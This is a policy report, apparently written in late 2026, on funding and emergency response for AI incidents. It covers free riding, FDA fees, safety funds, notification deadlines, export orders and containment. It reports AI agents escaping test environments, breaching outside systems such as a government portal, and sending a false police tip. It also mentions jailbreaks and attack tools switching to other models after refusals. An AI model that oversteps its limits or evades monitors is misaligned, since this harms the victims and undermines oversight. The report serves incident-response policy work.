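The meeting itself is the smallest of four costs. Two public research agencies paid for Asilomar. A standing body such as INPO costs more because it pays salaries every year. Compliance usually costs far more than either. The TSA's cost estimate for its proposed pipeline and transport rule averages about $730,000 a year per operator. Companies normally bear this cost and recover what they can from customers. That seems right for an AI developer that has to isolate its own tests. The fourth cost is help for organisations that cannot afford to defend themselves, such as small hospitals, water utilities and volunteer software maintainers.

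Even a cheap meeting can give its host influence over what happens afterwards. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a series of meetings with utilities, community banks and local governments. The second utilities meeting, in September, drew participants representing 40 states. OpenAI wanted to learn about participants' work and help them use its tools, so they probably heard less about competitors' tools or defences that need no AI.

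### Why each company waits for the others

Suppose ten AI companies could share an emergency desk that traces runaway agents and warns their victims. Suppose also that every $1 million paid in produces $3 million in benefits, spread equally, so each company receives $300,000 in benefits. If each company pays $1 million, the desk costs $10 million and produces $30 million in benefits. Each company then receives $3 million, a net gain of $2 million.

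But a company that keeps its $1 million loses only $300,000 in benefits, so it is $700,000 better off not paying, whatever the others do.

| Other companies that pay | Result for a company that pays | Result for a company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $2.0m gain | $2.7m gain |
| 5 | $0.8m gain | $1.5m gain |
| 0 | $0.7m loss | No gain or loss |

If all ten reason this way, nobody pays and there is no desk. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

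If a compulsory levy makes every company pay $1 million, each ends up $2 million ahead, so even a company that would never have donated the money could sensibly support the levy. An insurer can produce the same result without a law by charging non-contributors more than $700,000 extra. With a surcharge of $800,000, a company that stays out while the other nine pay gains $1.9 million, less than the $2 million it would gain by paying. A large customer could also refuse to buy from non-contributors, which works if each would lose more than $700,000 in profit.

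The more a company needs a particular insurer or customer, the stronger a condition like this is. American reactor owners can get their required property cover only from NEIL, but an AI developer could look for an insurer that didn't ask about the desk.

Real companies also differ in size. A company that expected 40 per cent of the benefits would get back $1.2 million for every $1 million it paid, so it would pay even if nobody else did. This may help explain why Google and Microsoft were willing to start Alpha-Omega, the open-source security fund, by themselves. A body can also keep some benefits for its members, as the Frontier Model Forum does with threat information. That gives developers a reason to join, but it leaves out companies like Hugging Face. Free riding is hardest to prevent when everyone benefits automatically, for example from a repair to a free software library.

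### Drug-approval fees since 1992

A regulator can also charge the companies it oversees. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which aimed to speed up decisions on new medicines. Under the original act, companies paid a fee for each application and annual fees for their factories and for products without generic competitors. The FDA was expected to use the money to meet agreed deadlines.

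Reviews did become faster. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), an audit for Congress, found that the fees helped the FDA increase its review staff from about 1,300 to 2,300. Between 1993 and 2001, the median approval time fell from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs, and from 21 months to 6 for drugs that promised a significant advance. Cantor's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* (1997) had already found that review and approval time fell by a third.

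But the FDA could meet a deadline without reaching a final decision. It could send the company a letter listing the remaining problems, which led to another round of review. The share of standard drugs and biological products approved in the first round fell from 54 per cent in 1998 to 37 per cent in 2001.

The fees could pay only for reviewing medicines, and the law also required the FDA to maintain its own spending on those reviews. When Congress did not fully fund staff pay rises, the agency cut other work. The staff for all other work, including food and medical devices, shrank from 7,736 in 1992 to 6,571 in 2000, and inspections of device makers declined. An AI regulator could face the same problem if its fees paid for testing new models but not for investigating incidents. The FDA's fee income was also hard to predict. From 1998 to 2002, the agency collected about $57 million less than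 expected because companies submitted fewer applications.

It is harder to tell whether faster reviews made medicines less safe. GAO found that 5.34 per cent of the drugs approved from 1997 to 2000 had been withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 1.56 per cent of those approved in the previous four years. The FDA objected that these percentages rested on very few withdrawals. The objection is reasonable, because the rate rose only from 3.10 per cent for drugs approved in the eight years before the act to 3.47 per cent for those approved in the eight years after it.

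Daniel Carpenter of Harvard found stronger evidence by looking at how close each approval came to its deadline. Of 97 drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, 14 per cent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of 216 others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The Harvard Gazette (2008) reported that drugs approved just before the deadline were two to three times more likely to be withdrawn than those approved in the months after it. Carpenter cautioned that nobody could say of any single drug that two more months would have made the difference. His results are a better argument against tight deadlines than against fees, but the FDA accepted the two together.

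That bargain is one reason critics speak of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Fees supplied more than 70 per cent of the FDA's budget for human drugs in 2025, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026). Every five years the agency and the industry negotiate in private over how to use the money. The FDA holds separate meetings for the public, but 45 of the 54 participants whose links the researchers examined in the latest round had ties to the pharmaceutical industry. These ties do not prove that participants said what the companies wanted, but they make the public meetings a weak check on the private ones.

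Studies cited in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* suggest that repeated renegotiation has increased the industry's influence, with wider use of fast approval routes and acceptance of weaker clinical data. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes officials moving back and forth between the FDA and the industry, sometimes into lucrative consulting jobs, but argues that regulatory capture only partly explains their relationship. A government could reduce the risk by setting the fee and the regulator's targets itself rather than negotiating them with the companies that pay.

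### Comparing the sources of money

| Source | Stability | Independence | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member dues (INPO) | Good while leaving is costly | Weak if members control the board | Members pay, though outsiders may benefit |
| Charges passed to users (NERC) | High, because users cannot opt out | High if a regulator approves the budget | People pay according to use, whatever their income |
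| Fees paid to a regulator (the FDA) | Fairly high, but income varies with applications | At risk if companies negotiate the terms | The companies that need the service pay |
| General taxation (the UK AI Security Institute) | Depends on each government's priorities | High from industry, low from politicians | Everyone pays, including people who never use AI |
| Donated credits (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Low, because the donor can stop | Low, because recipients rely on the donor's product | Recipients pay little, but the donor chooses them |

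A compulsory annual charge on AI developers would be the best way to fund a body that inspects them, because the body's income would not depend on pleasing them or on how many models they released. Taxation suits hospitals and water utilities better, because the public needs them to keep running and a charge on utilities would fall hardest on small ones with few customers to share the bill.

### What developers and governments have paid

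The developers' main joint research fund is small. The Frontier Model Forum set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million from the Forum's four founding companies, three charitable foundations and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported that over $5 million had gone to 11 organisations, chosen from more than 100 proposals. One recipient, Apollo Research, was building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly work against their instructions.

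The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally managed the fund but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which is funded by member firms' fees and overseen by a board of their representatives, then took over. Developers therefore now oversee the body that manages grants for research into their own products. The grants may still be good, but a researcher with unwelcome findings might reasonably worry about their next application. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects.

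Companies have promised far more in credits, which let the recipient use their models free or at a discount. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. The credits were also open to rich partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which is defensible because millions of people depend on their systems. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects.

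On 3 September OpenAI announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, worth $1 billion, and said it wanted recipients to use the money within six months. Priority groups include water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks and volunteer maintainers. OpenAI had already committed $10 million in credits, with security companies such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits among the first recipients. After attacks on American water systems, it also offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help.

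The announcement is inconsistent about what the $1 billion covers. One passage includes training, technical support and partnerships, while another describes the whole sum as subsidised access to OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Announced $1B in Defensive Tools for Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes it as product credits and subsidised access. Either way, the amount is hard to compare with a cash grant. At Anthropic's price of $125 per million tokens (fragments of words) of Mythos Preview output, $1 million in credits buys 8 billion tokens. Outsiders do not know what those tokens cost Anthropic to produce, so they cannot tell how much it has given up.

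Credits can pay for a search through old code, but not for an engineer to replace a pump controller. The donor also decides who receives them, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that submitting the form guarantees neither funding nor access. A small utility that relies on the programme may have to start paying when the six months end. OpenAI could make the offer more useful by publishing how many utilities received help and how many flaws those utilities repaired.

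Britain has made one of the larger continuing commitments among governments. Its AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It can also provide more than £15 million in research grants. The UK government separately announced a £5 million programme, run by the institute, with grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 projects at the maximum. This money pays for testing and research, so a hospital would need other funds to replace insecure equipment.

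### An illustrative levy

A compulsory levy could raise a similar amount from the companies that are spending most on AI. In *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware (2026) gives the four companies' combined plans for capital spending, which is money for lasting assets such as data centres. The following calculation is only an illustration, since no government has proposed this levy:

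$100 million ÷ $725 billion = 0.0138 per cent

To fund a body that costs $100 million a year, the companies would pay about 1.4 cents for every $100 they spent. One that planned to spend $200 billion would owe about $28 million a year. The entire AI Safety Fund, at $10 million, would cover the body's costs for about five weeks. A further $1 billion a year for hospitals, water utilities and maintainers would add about 14 cents per $100.

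Capital spending would be an imperfect base for the levy. It includes assets unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and misses developers that rent computing power, although cloud companies would probably pass some of the cost on to them. Congress would also have to approve the levy and could reduce it later. But the sum is small enough that the companies could hardly argue that they can't afford it.

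### Profiting from the danger

Many security specialists distrust appeals for money from companies that helped create the danger. In *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI's Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (Alger, 2026), John Gallagher of Viakoo, a connected-device security company, compared the August open letter to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". He suspected that developers wanted to shift liability to the organisations attacked, but he agreed that the threat was urgent. Chris Hughes of Noma Security pointed out that many of the signatories would earn more if businesses spent more on security.

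The letter asked governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI through "trusted security providers and partners", as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action*. Some of that public money could therefore go to companies that signed the letter. Donald McFarlane of the security company Xcape described the proposal to CPO Magazine as "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution". OpenAI already offers verified government bodies its ordinary defensive service at half price, but charges them the standard price for its more specialised one.

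The developers reply that dangerous abilities will spread whatever any one of them does. Anthropic argued in April that models as capable as Mythos would soon reach people less committed to using them safely, so defenders needed a head start. OpenAI calls this period the "defender's window". On this view, withholding the tools would leave hospitals worse off, and the credits are meant to reach organisations that could not pay. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, likewise told Alger that keeping such abilities from attackers was unlikely to work for long.

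This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, since an attacker can download an open-weight model without permission. But it does not show that taxpayers should pay for that access, and it does not excuse the damage done by a developer's own agents. Jake Williams of IANS Research, a security advisory firm, thought the letter shifted attention from the companies' own mistakes to a claim that AI attacks are inevitable. A developer whose agent breaks into a hospital should pay for the repairs in money, because credits for its own models would be poor compensation.

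Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually take over this work. If a levy funded it, that body could buy whichever company's tools worked best. It could also pay for the basic measures McFarlane wanted first, which don't require an AI model, such as backups and taking industrial controllers off the public internet.

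## What emergency measures for AI incidents would require

An emergency desk for AI would need steady funding and staff who know when an incident has begun, whom to call and what they can order. Handling an incident takes six steps: detection, notification, decision, containment, recovery and review. By December 2026 the United States had voluntary advice on most of these steps for companies that train or test AI agents, but it had few binding rules, and no official had clear legal power to stop a dangerous test.

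### Detection: deciding what counts

A monitor can show that an agent has contacted an unfamiliar computer, but staff also need a definition of an incident to decide whether to raise the alarm. NIST, the NSA and CISA supplied one in their guidance of 16 October 2026. They define a control incident as an event in which an agent significantly oversteps its limits on its own, whether or not anybody is hurt. A near-miss is an event that stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies' examples include agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without permission. The false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police would therefore qualify.

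An earlier paper by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, set a higher threshold. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system and the consequences could be catastrophic. A low threshold is better for warnings, because a harmless near-miss can reveal a fault that other developers share, but drastic steps such as withdrawing a model from its users are better reserved for more serious incidents. The October guidance advises companies to score the severity of incidents, but a government could act on those scores only if every company used the same scale.

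The definition leaves out actions that an adversary caused. If an agent follows instructions that a criminal hid in a web page, the guidance treats the agent as instructed, and it treats a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. This is sensible for research into why agents misbehave, but it is a poor test for an emergency because nobody may know the cause in the first hours. Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it. An alarm should depend on what the agent did, and investigators can work out the cause later.

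The ten practices follow the stages of an incident.

| Stage | Practices | One thing a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and procedures. | Let agents connect only to approved addresses |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Respond | 5. Preserve evidence. 6. Stop the activity. | Keep records of actions the system refused, as well as those it allowed |
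| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. | Give the victim's investigators timelines and transcripts |

The first practice would have made the biggest difference in 2026, because a strict list of approved addresses would have blocked most of the traffic from the misconfigured test environments. The guidance also tells companies to expect agents to find such mistakes often. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should start or resume a test only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Companies don't have to prove that they follow the guidance, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect courts, insurers and customers to use the practices as a benchmark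 for reasonable care, which could give the guidance some force without a new law.

The Mitiga executive complains in TechRadar that the guidance, written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, overlooks victims. In 2026, agents reached organisations including Hugging Face, the Australian government's Medicare portal and the US State Department, and he says none of those affected was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also points out that under the guidance developers should monitor the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but the guidance does not mention the records of which accounts and permissions an agent used, which are often the only records a victim has. His company sells incident investigation to such victims, so he has an interest in the complaint, and the eighth practice is for developers to notify and help victims. But he is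 right that a hospital would find little in the document about what to do itself.

Speakers at a NIST workshop in May, which had more than 400 participants, said that existing monitoring can miss unauthorised actions by AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, with one part on attacks on AI systems and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction.

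### Notification: whom the law protects

The organisation under attack has the greatest need to hear from the developer, because it can secure its own systems, but the new AI laws mostly require developers to notify other parties.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

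California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe also counts. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so it may well have fallen outside the law. New York's law sets a limit of 72 hours but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. A US Senate bill would apply the same limit to large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

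None of these reporting deadlines applies to warning the victim. Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to warn its customers, so they would have put the duty on Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had most of the information. A developer that wants to warn a victim may also not know whom to contact, and the Paris Call's signatories only agreed to explore an alert system.

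American companies that share warnings rely heavily on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Besides protecting monitoring and joint work between competitors, the Act keeps commercial information confidential once the government has it and lets a company share a legal analysis without losing the right to keep it out of court, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains. The Act covers signs of cyber threats and ways of defending against them, so it would probably cover a warning about stolen credentials. It is less certain to cover a report on a model that lies to its testers.

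Congress has let this protection lapse twice since the autumn of 2025, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version when 35 business associations appealed for the extension on 1 November (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has resisted a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, a Treasury clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, depends on the Act. If the Act lapses again, a lawyer asked to approve an urgent warning might reasonably want to wait.

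Developers took far longer than any of these periods in 2026. Anthropic did not notice for 72 days that its model had sent the false tip in Philadelphia. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents had breached the Medicare portal. Many organisations delete security logs after 90 days, according to an article in TechRadar. That would have left investigators six days to copy the evidence in the Australian case, and no time after Google's delay of roughly four months. CNA reported that some incidents came to light only because independent researchers found them. Because the delays had different causes, a shorter deadline might have hurried a company that knew about an incident and stayed silent, but it could not have helped one that had not yet looked.

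### Fourteen minutes against the deadlines

Attacks that use AI can finish before anyone has started an official report. The FBI said that some took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. Microsoft reported one in which a tool took data from a cloud password store in five minutes, according to ABC News' *What is ARTEX*.

Suppose a runaway agent works at a pace between those two speeds and takes 14 minutes to steal a company's data. It breaks in at 9.00 on Monday 7 December 2026 and has the data by 9.14, when the developer notices.

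| Latest time for a report | Rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 December, 9.14 | California, if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours |
| Wednesday 9 December, 9.14 | EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Thursday 10 December, 9.14 | New York, had its law been in force | 72 hours |
| Saturday 12 December, 9.14 | EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
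| Tuesday 22 December, 9.14 | California, other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

The shortest deadline is about 100 times as long as the intrusion, and the longest is more than 1,500 times as long. Even the 12 hours that the TSA first gave pipeline companies were about 50 times as long. These comparisons understate the possible delay, because the periods start only when a company discovers or establishes what happened. Under a 15-day rule, Anthropic could have reported the Philadelphia tip 87 days after the event and still met the deadline.

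It makes more sense to separate the warning from the full report than to shorten the reporting deadlines to an hour, which would not save the first victim and would produce reports with little in them. The warning could go out within minutes, automatically if necessary, with the address the attack came from, the credentials involved and a telephone number. The full report could follow days later. Europe's general cybersecurity law already works a little like this, giving operators of essential services 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification.

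### Decision: who can take a model offline

The United States issued an emergency order in June 2026 under a law written for another purpose. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The company could not reliably determine its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers the same day, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

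The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found what the government considered a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials thought it could give Fable the abilities of Mythos, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders could not judge between the two accounts because the government did not publish the letter.

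Commerce cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, called both uses novel. The second power concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign person. The department had also advised companies three times that letting customers use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the department lacked that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

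On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. DW reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Commerce kept the right to bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

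The government can get a closed model off the market within hours. But an export order would have been little use in July, because it restricts foreigners' access, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test that American engineers could lawfully have continued. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a blunt tool. The block on Mythos also hurt defenders, who lost access along with everyone else.

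Since August 2026 the European Commission has had powers designed for this purpose. It can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a firmer legal basis than Commerce had, but the procedure suits a dispute lasting weeks. The Commission can first open a formal dialogue with the company, and a demand to reduce a risk normally depends on an evaluation. The Commission probably also could not order the withdrawal of a prototype that its developer had never put on the market.

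It is even harder for officials to order that computing power be cut off. A cloud company can suspend a customer under its contract, and prosecutors can ask a court to let them seize a criminal's servers. But no American statute clearly allows an official to order a cloud company to stop a developer's training run because an agent has escaped. The TSA's powers over pipelines and the energy secretary's powers over the grid do not extend to AI companies. For now, the quickest decision would have to come from the developer or its cloud provider, so an emergency plan would need to name the person at each who can make it at any hour.

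### Containment: stopping agents and copied tools

At the speeds reported in 2026, the first response has to be automated. The October guidance recommends that developers shut down an affected run automatically and pause similar agents. They should also have a shutdown policy for when the monitors fail or an agent tampers with them.

Passwords and access tokens that an agent has copied still work after the agent is shut down, until they are revoked. The developer and each affected company therefore have to revoke their own credentials and look for anything the agent left behind, such as a new account, a published package or a note to other agents. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can act through many connected services at once.

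Much of this is impossible without a list, made beforehand, of the accounts and keys that an organisation's AI systems use. Saul (2026), who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, tells organisations to make one and to decide what they can isolate without stopping the business. Otherwise frightened managers may turn everything off. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, likewise fears that organisations which can't tell how far an AI incident has spread will suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Even a careful company has to weigh protection against disruption. In October, after attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise, which sells IT management software, the company took several of its cloud services offline. The shutdown presumably protected some customers but interrupted others' work.

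These measures assume that somebody controls the system doing the damage, which is not true of copied tools. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a program for testing computer security. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, but it connects to models from other companies and divides an attack among several agents, so a person with little skill only has to give it a target. By August, criminals were using it. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports an FBI estimate that attackers took the personal data of 67,000 people through South Korean financial institutions.

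ARTEX's developer removed the original on 8 October and ended support, but others had already copied it. Altered versions, archives and a commercial edition were still circulating when the FBI issued its warning on 13 November, according to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*. Check Point, a security company, found 1,608 working installations open to the internet. Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,465. About 650 of those appeared to be identical machines from the same hosting, so the number of separate users may be much smaller (Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*). Neither company could count installations behind firewalls.

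The AI companies whose models ARTEX uses can close the accounts of attackers they identify, but this has limited effect because attackers can switch models. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Check Point examined ten installations that had exposed their own databases and saw an operator change to more permissive Chinese models after meeting resistance from Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Companies would have to coordinate refusals just to slow such an operator, who could still run an open-weight model on his own machine.

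Containment then depends on the potential victims. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told ABC News that these tools exploit familiar weaknesses, only faster and against more targets, so defenders know what to repair. The attackers' agents are also fast but not always reliable. In one cryptocurrency campaign, agents produced more than 400,000 messages without further orders from their operator, but the campaign earned nothing. Some of the agents mistook a server's success response for a completed theft.

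### Recovery: too few responders

A developer restarting an agent after an incident should rebuild the system from verified copies and check that the monitors and shutdown controls work. If the incident occurred in training, careless corrections could, according to the guidance, reinforce the behaviour that caused it or teach the model to misbehave in ways that are harder to detect. The company's leaders then record the risk they are accepting. No outsider has to approve the restart, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept Peach Bottom closed until it was satisfied.

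Victims' more basic problem is finding someone to help. Reuters asked 16 technology, insurance and security companies in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan about October 2026. Most had seen attacks rise by 30 to 100 per cent compared with a year earlier or with other months of 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). The head of Sygnia, an Israeli response firm, said it turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as in the first half of the year. When one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the attackers said they were too busy and promised to get back to the company later.

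The survey does not show that serious harm rose as fast as the workload. Rapid7 counted 41 per cent more attacks but about the same number of critical incidents. Sophos and Huntress saw no more cases than the year before, though Sophos billed 23 per cent more hours. All these companies sell security services and so have a reason to report increases, which makes the reports of no increase somewhat more credible. But if even a few large firms are fully booked on the same day, a small hospital without a contract will be among the last to get help.

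The European Union has begun to pay for incident-response capacity in advance. Its Cybersecurity Reserve consists of private firms that have agreed to help when a member state or EU institution asks, and the EU's cybersecurity agency received €36 million to run it for three years. The reserve will help if its contracts guarantee staff during a surge, but it will fail when several countries call at once if they only list firms that are already turning clients away. The United States could make a similar arrangement for water utilities and hospitals, which cannot always outbid banks for responders' time.

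### Review: keeping the evidence honest

AI incidents are hard to reconstruct because the same model can behave differently when it repeats a task. Investigators need the original records, including the model's weights, its written reasoning and the tool requests the system refused. Under the guidance, companies should keep these records, have people verify the main facts and cross-check with models from a different family. The guidance also recommends outside auditors.

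A company can still choose what an auditor sees, as OpenAI did after the July attack. Legal advice may narrow access further. The National Law Review article suggests that companies consider having counsel direct investigations so they can keep the results from opponents in court. That is ordinary advice for a company facing a lawsuit, but it works against a system meant to help other developers learn what went wrong.

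The government has no permanent body to investigate AI incidents. It dismissed the members of the board that examined the Log4j flaw, and the October guidance only invites companies to share details with NIST and the NSA. A permanent board with access to the records could publish the cause of an incident without revealing trade secrets, much as aviation investigators do after a crash.

### The protocol that followed Christchurch

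Technology companies have built an emergency procedure they can use without waiting for a government order. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Users copied the video faster than moderators could remove it, and Facebook took down or blocked 1.5 million copies in the first day. Two months later, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and President Macron gathered governments and companies in Paris. The companies agreed to prepare a joint response through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017.

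At the forum's lowest response level, staff alert members to an attack and find out whether the attacker has put anything online. The forum activates its highest level, the Content Incident Protocol, when footage by an attacker or accomplice of a killing or attempted killing is spreading across members' services. Members then share hashes, digital fingerprints that let each company find copies of a video without passing the video around. The forum first activated the protocol after the attack near a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in October 2019. It did so again after shootings in Glendale, Arizona, in May 2020, and in Buffalo, New York, and Memphis, Tennessee, in 2022.

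The Buffalo attack showed both the value and the limits of the procedure. The streaming service Twitch stopped the broadcast within two minutes of the first violence, but somebody had saved a copy, and a copy posted on another site drew more than 3 million views. A company outside the procedure can undo much of the work of those inside it, just as a single registry could have undermined the response to Conficker. Civil-liberties groups have also criticised the forum because outsiders cannot check which material its shared database marks as terrorist.

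AI developers could copy the grading more easily than the fingerprints, because two attacks by the same agent may look different, whereas copies of a video are nearly identical. Companies can still share lists of stolen credentials, malicious package names and the addresses from which an attack came. If an agent left its test environment but reached nobody, the developer might privately notify other developers. If it entered an outside company's systems, the developer would have to call that company. If agents were moving through the networks of several hospitals, the developer would stop the models involved and the government would take part. The companies would have to agree on these grades in advance, because they could not negotiate a threshold in 14 minutes.

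### Misuse, false alarms and permanence

Emergency powers allow officials to act before they have all the facts, so they will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic said the June order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a narrow jailbreak, and that the same standard would stop almost every new model. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with no product at stake, also thought the information Amazon's researchers obtained was much more useful to defenders than to attackers.

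False alarms could also lead companies to stop telling officials about flaws, for example if officials twice withdraw a model over a minor one. The June order followed a report from another company, and researchers who find the next jailbreak will know that reporting it could lead to a similar order. A graded response would lessen this problem because officials could begin by privately demanding a repair.

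A power exercised through unpublished letters is also easy to misuse. A government could punish a company it dislikes or accept a competitor's complaint too readily. There is no evidence that either happened in June, and Amazon, as a large investor in Anthropic, had reasons to want the company to succeed. But the Pentagon had already quarrelled with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the government's failure to publish its reasons was bound to raise suspicion. Officials may need to keep a method of attack secret from the public, but they have much less reason to keep it from the company that has to fix the vulnerability. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

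The energy department kept renewing its order for the Michigan coal plant, while Commerce ended its controls in less than three weeks. Commerce's action could still have permanent effects, though they would be less obvious. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that separate enforcement decisions can add up to a rule that nobody debated. Commerce's claim that using a model remotely can count as an export could outlast the order that relied on it, and so could the department's right to reimpose the controls.

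Anthropic, despite its objections, said that governments should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set out in law. Congress could write such a law narrowly. An official ordering a block would give the company written reasons, the order would lapse after a fixed number of days unless a more senior official renewed it, and a court could review it quickly. Section 215A already sets a time limit of 15 days on orders for the power grid. An AI version would also have to cover internal tests, which is the provision developers are likely to resist most.
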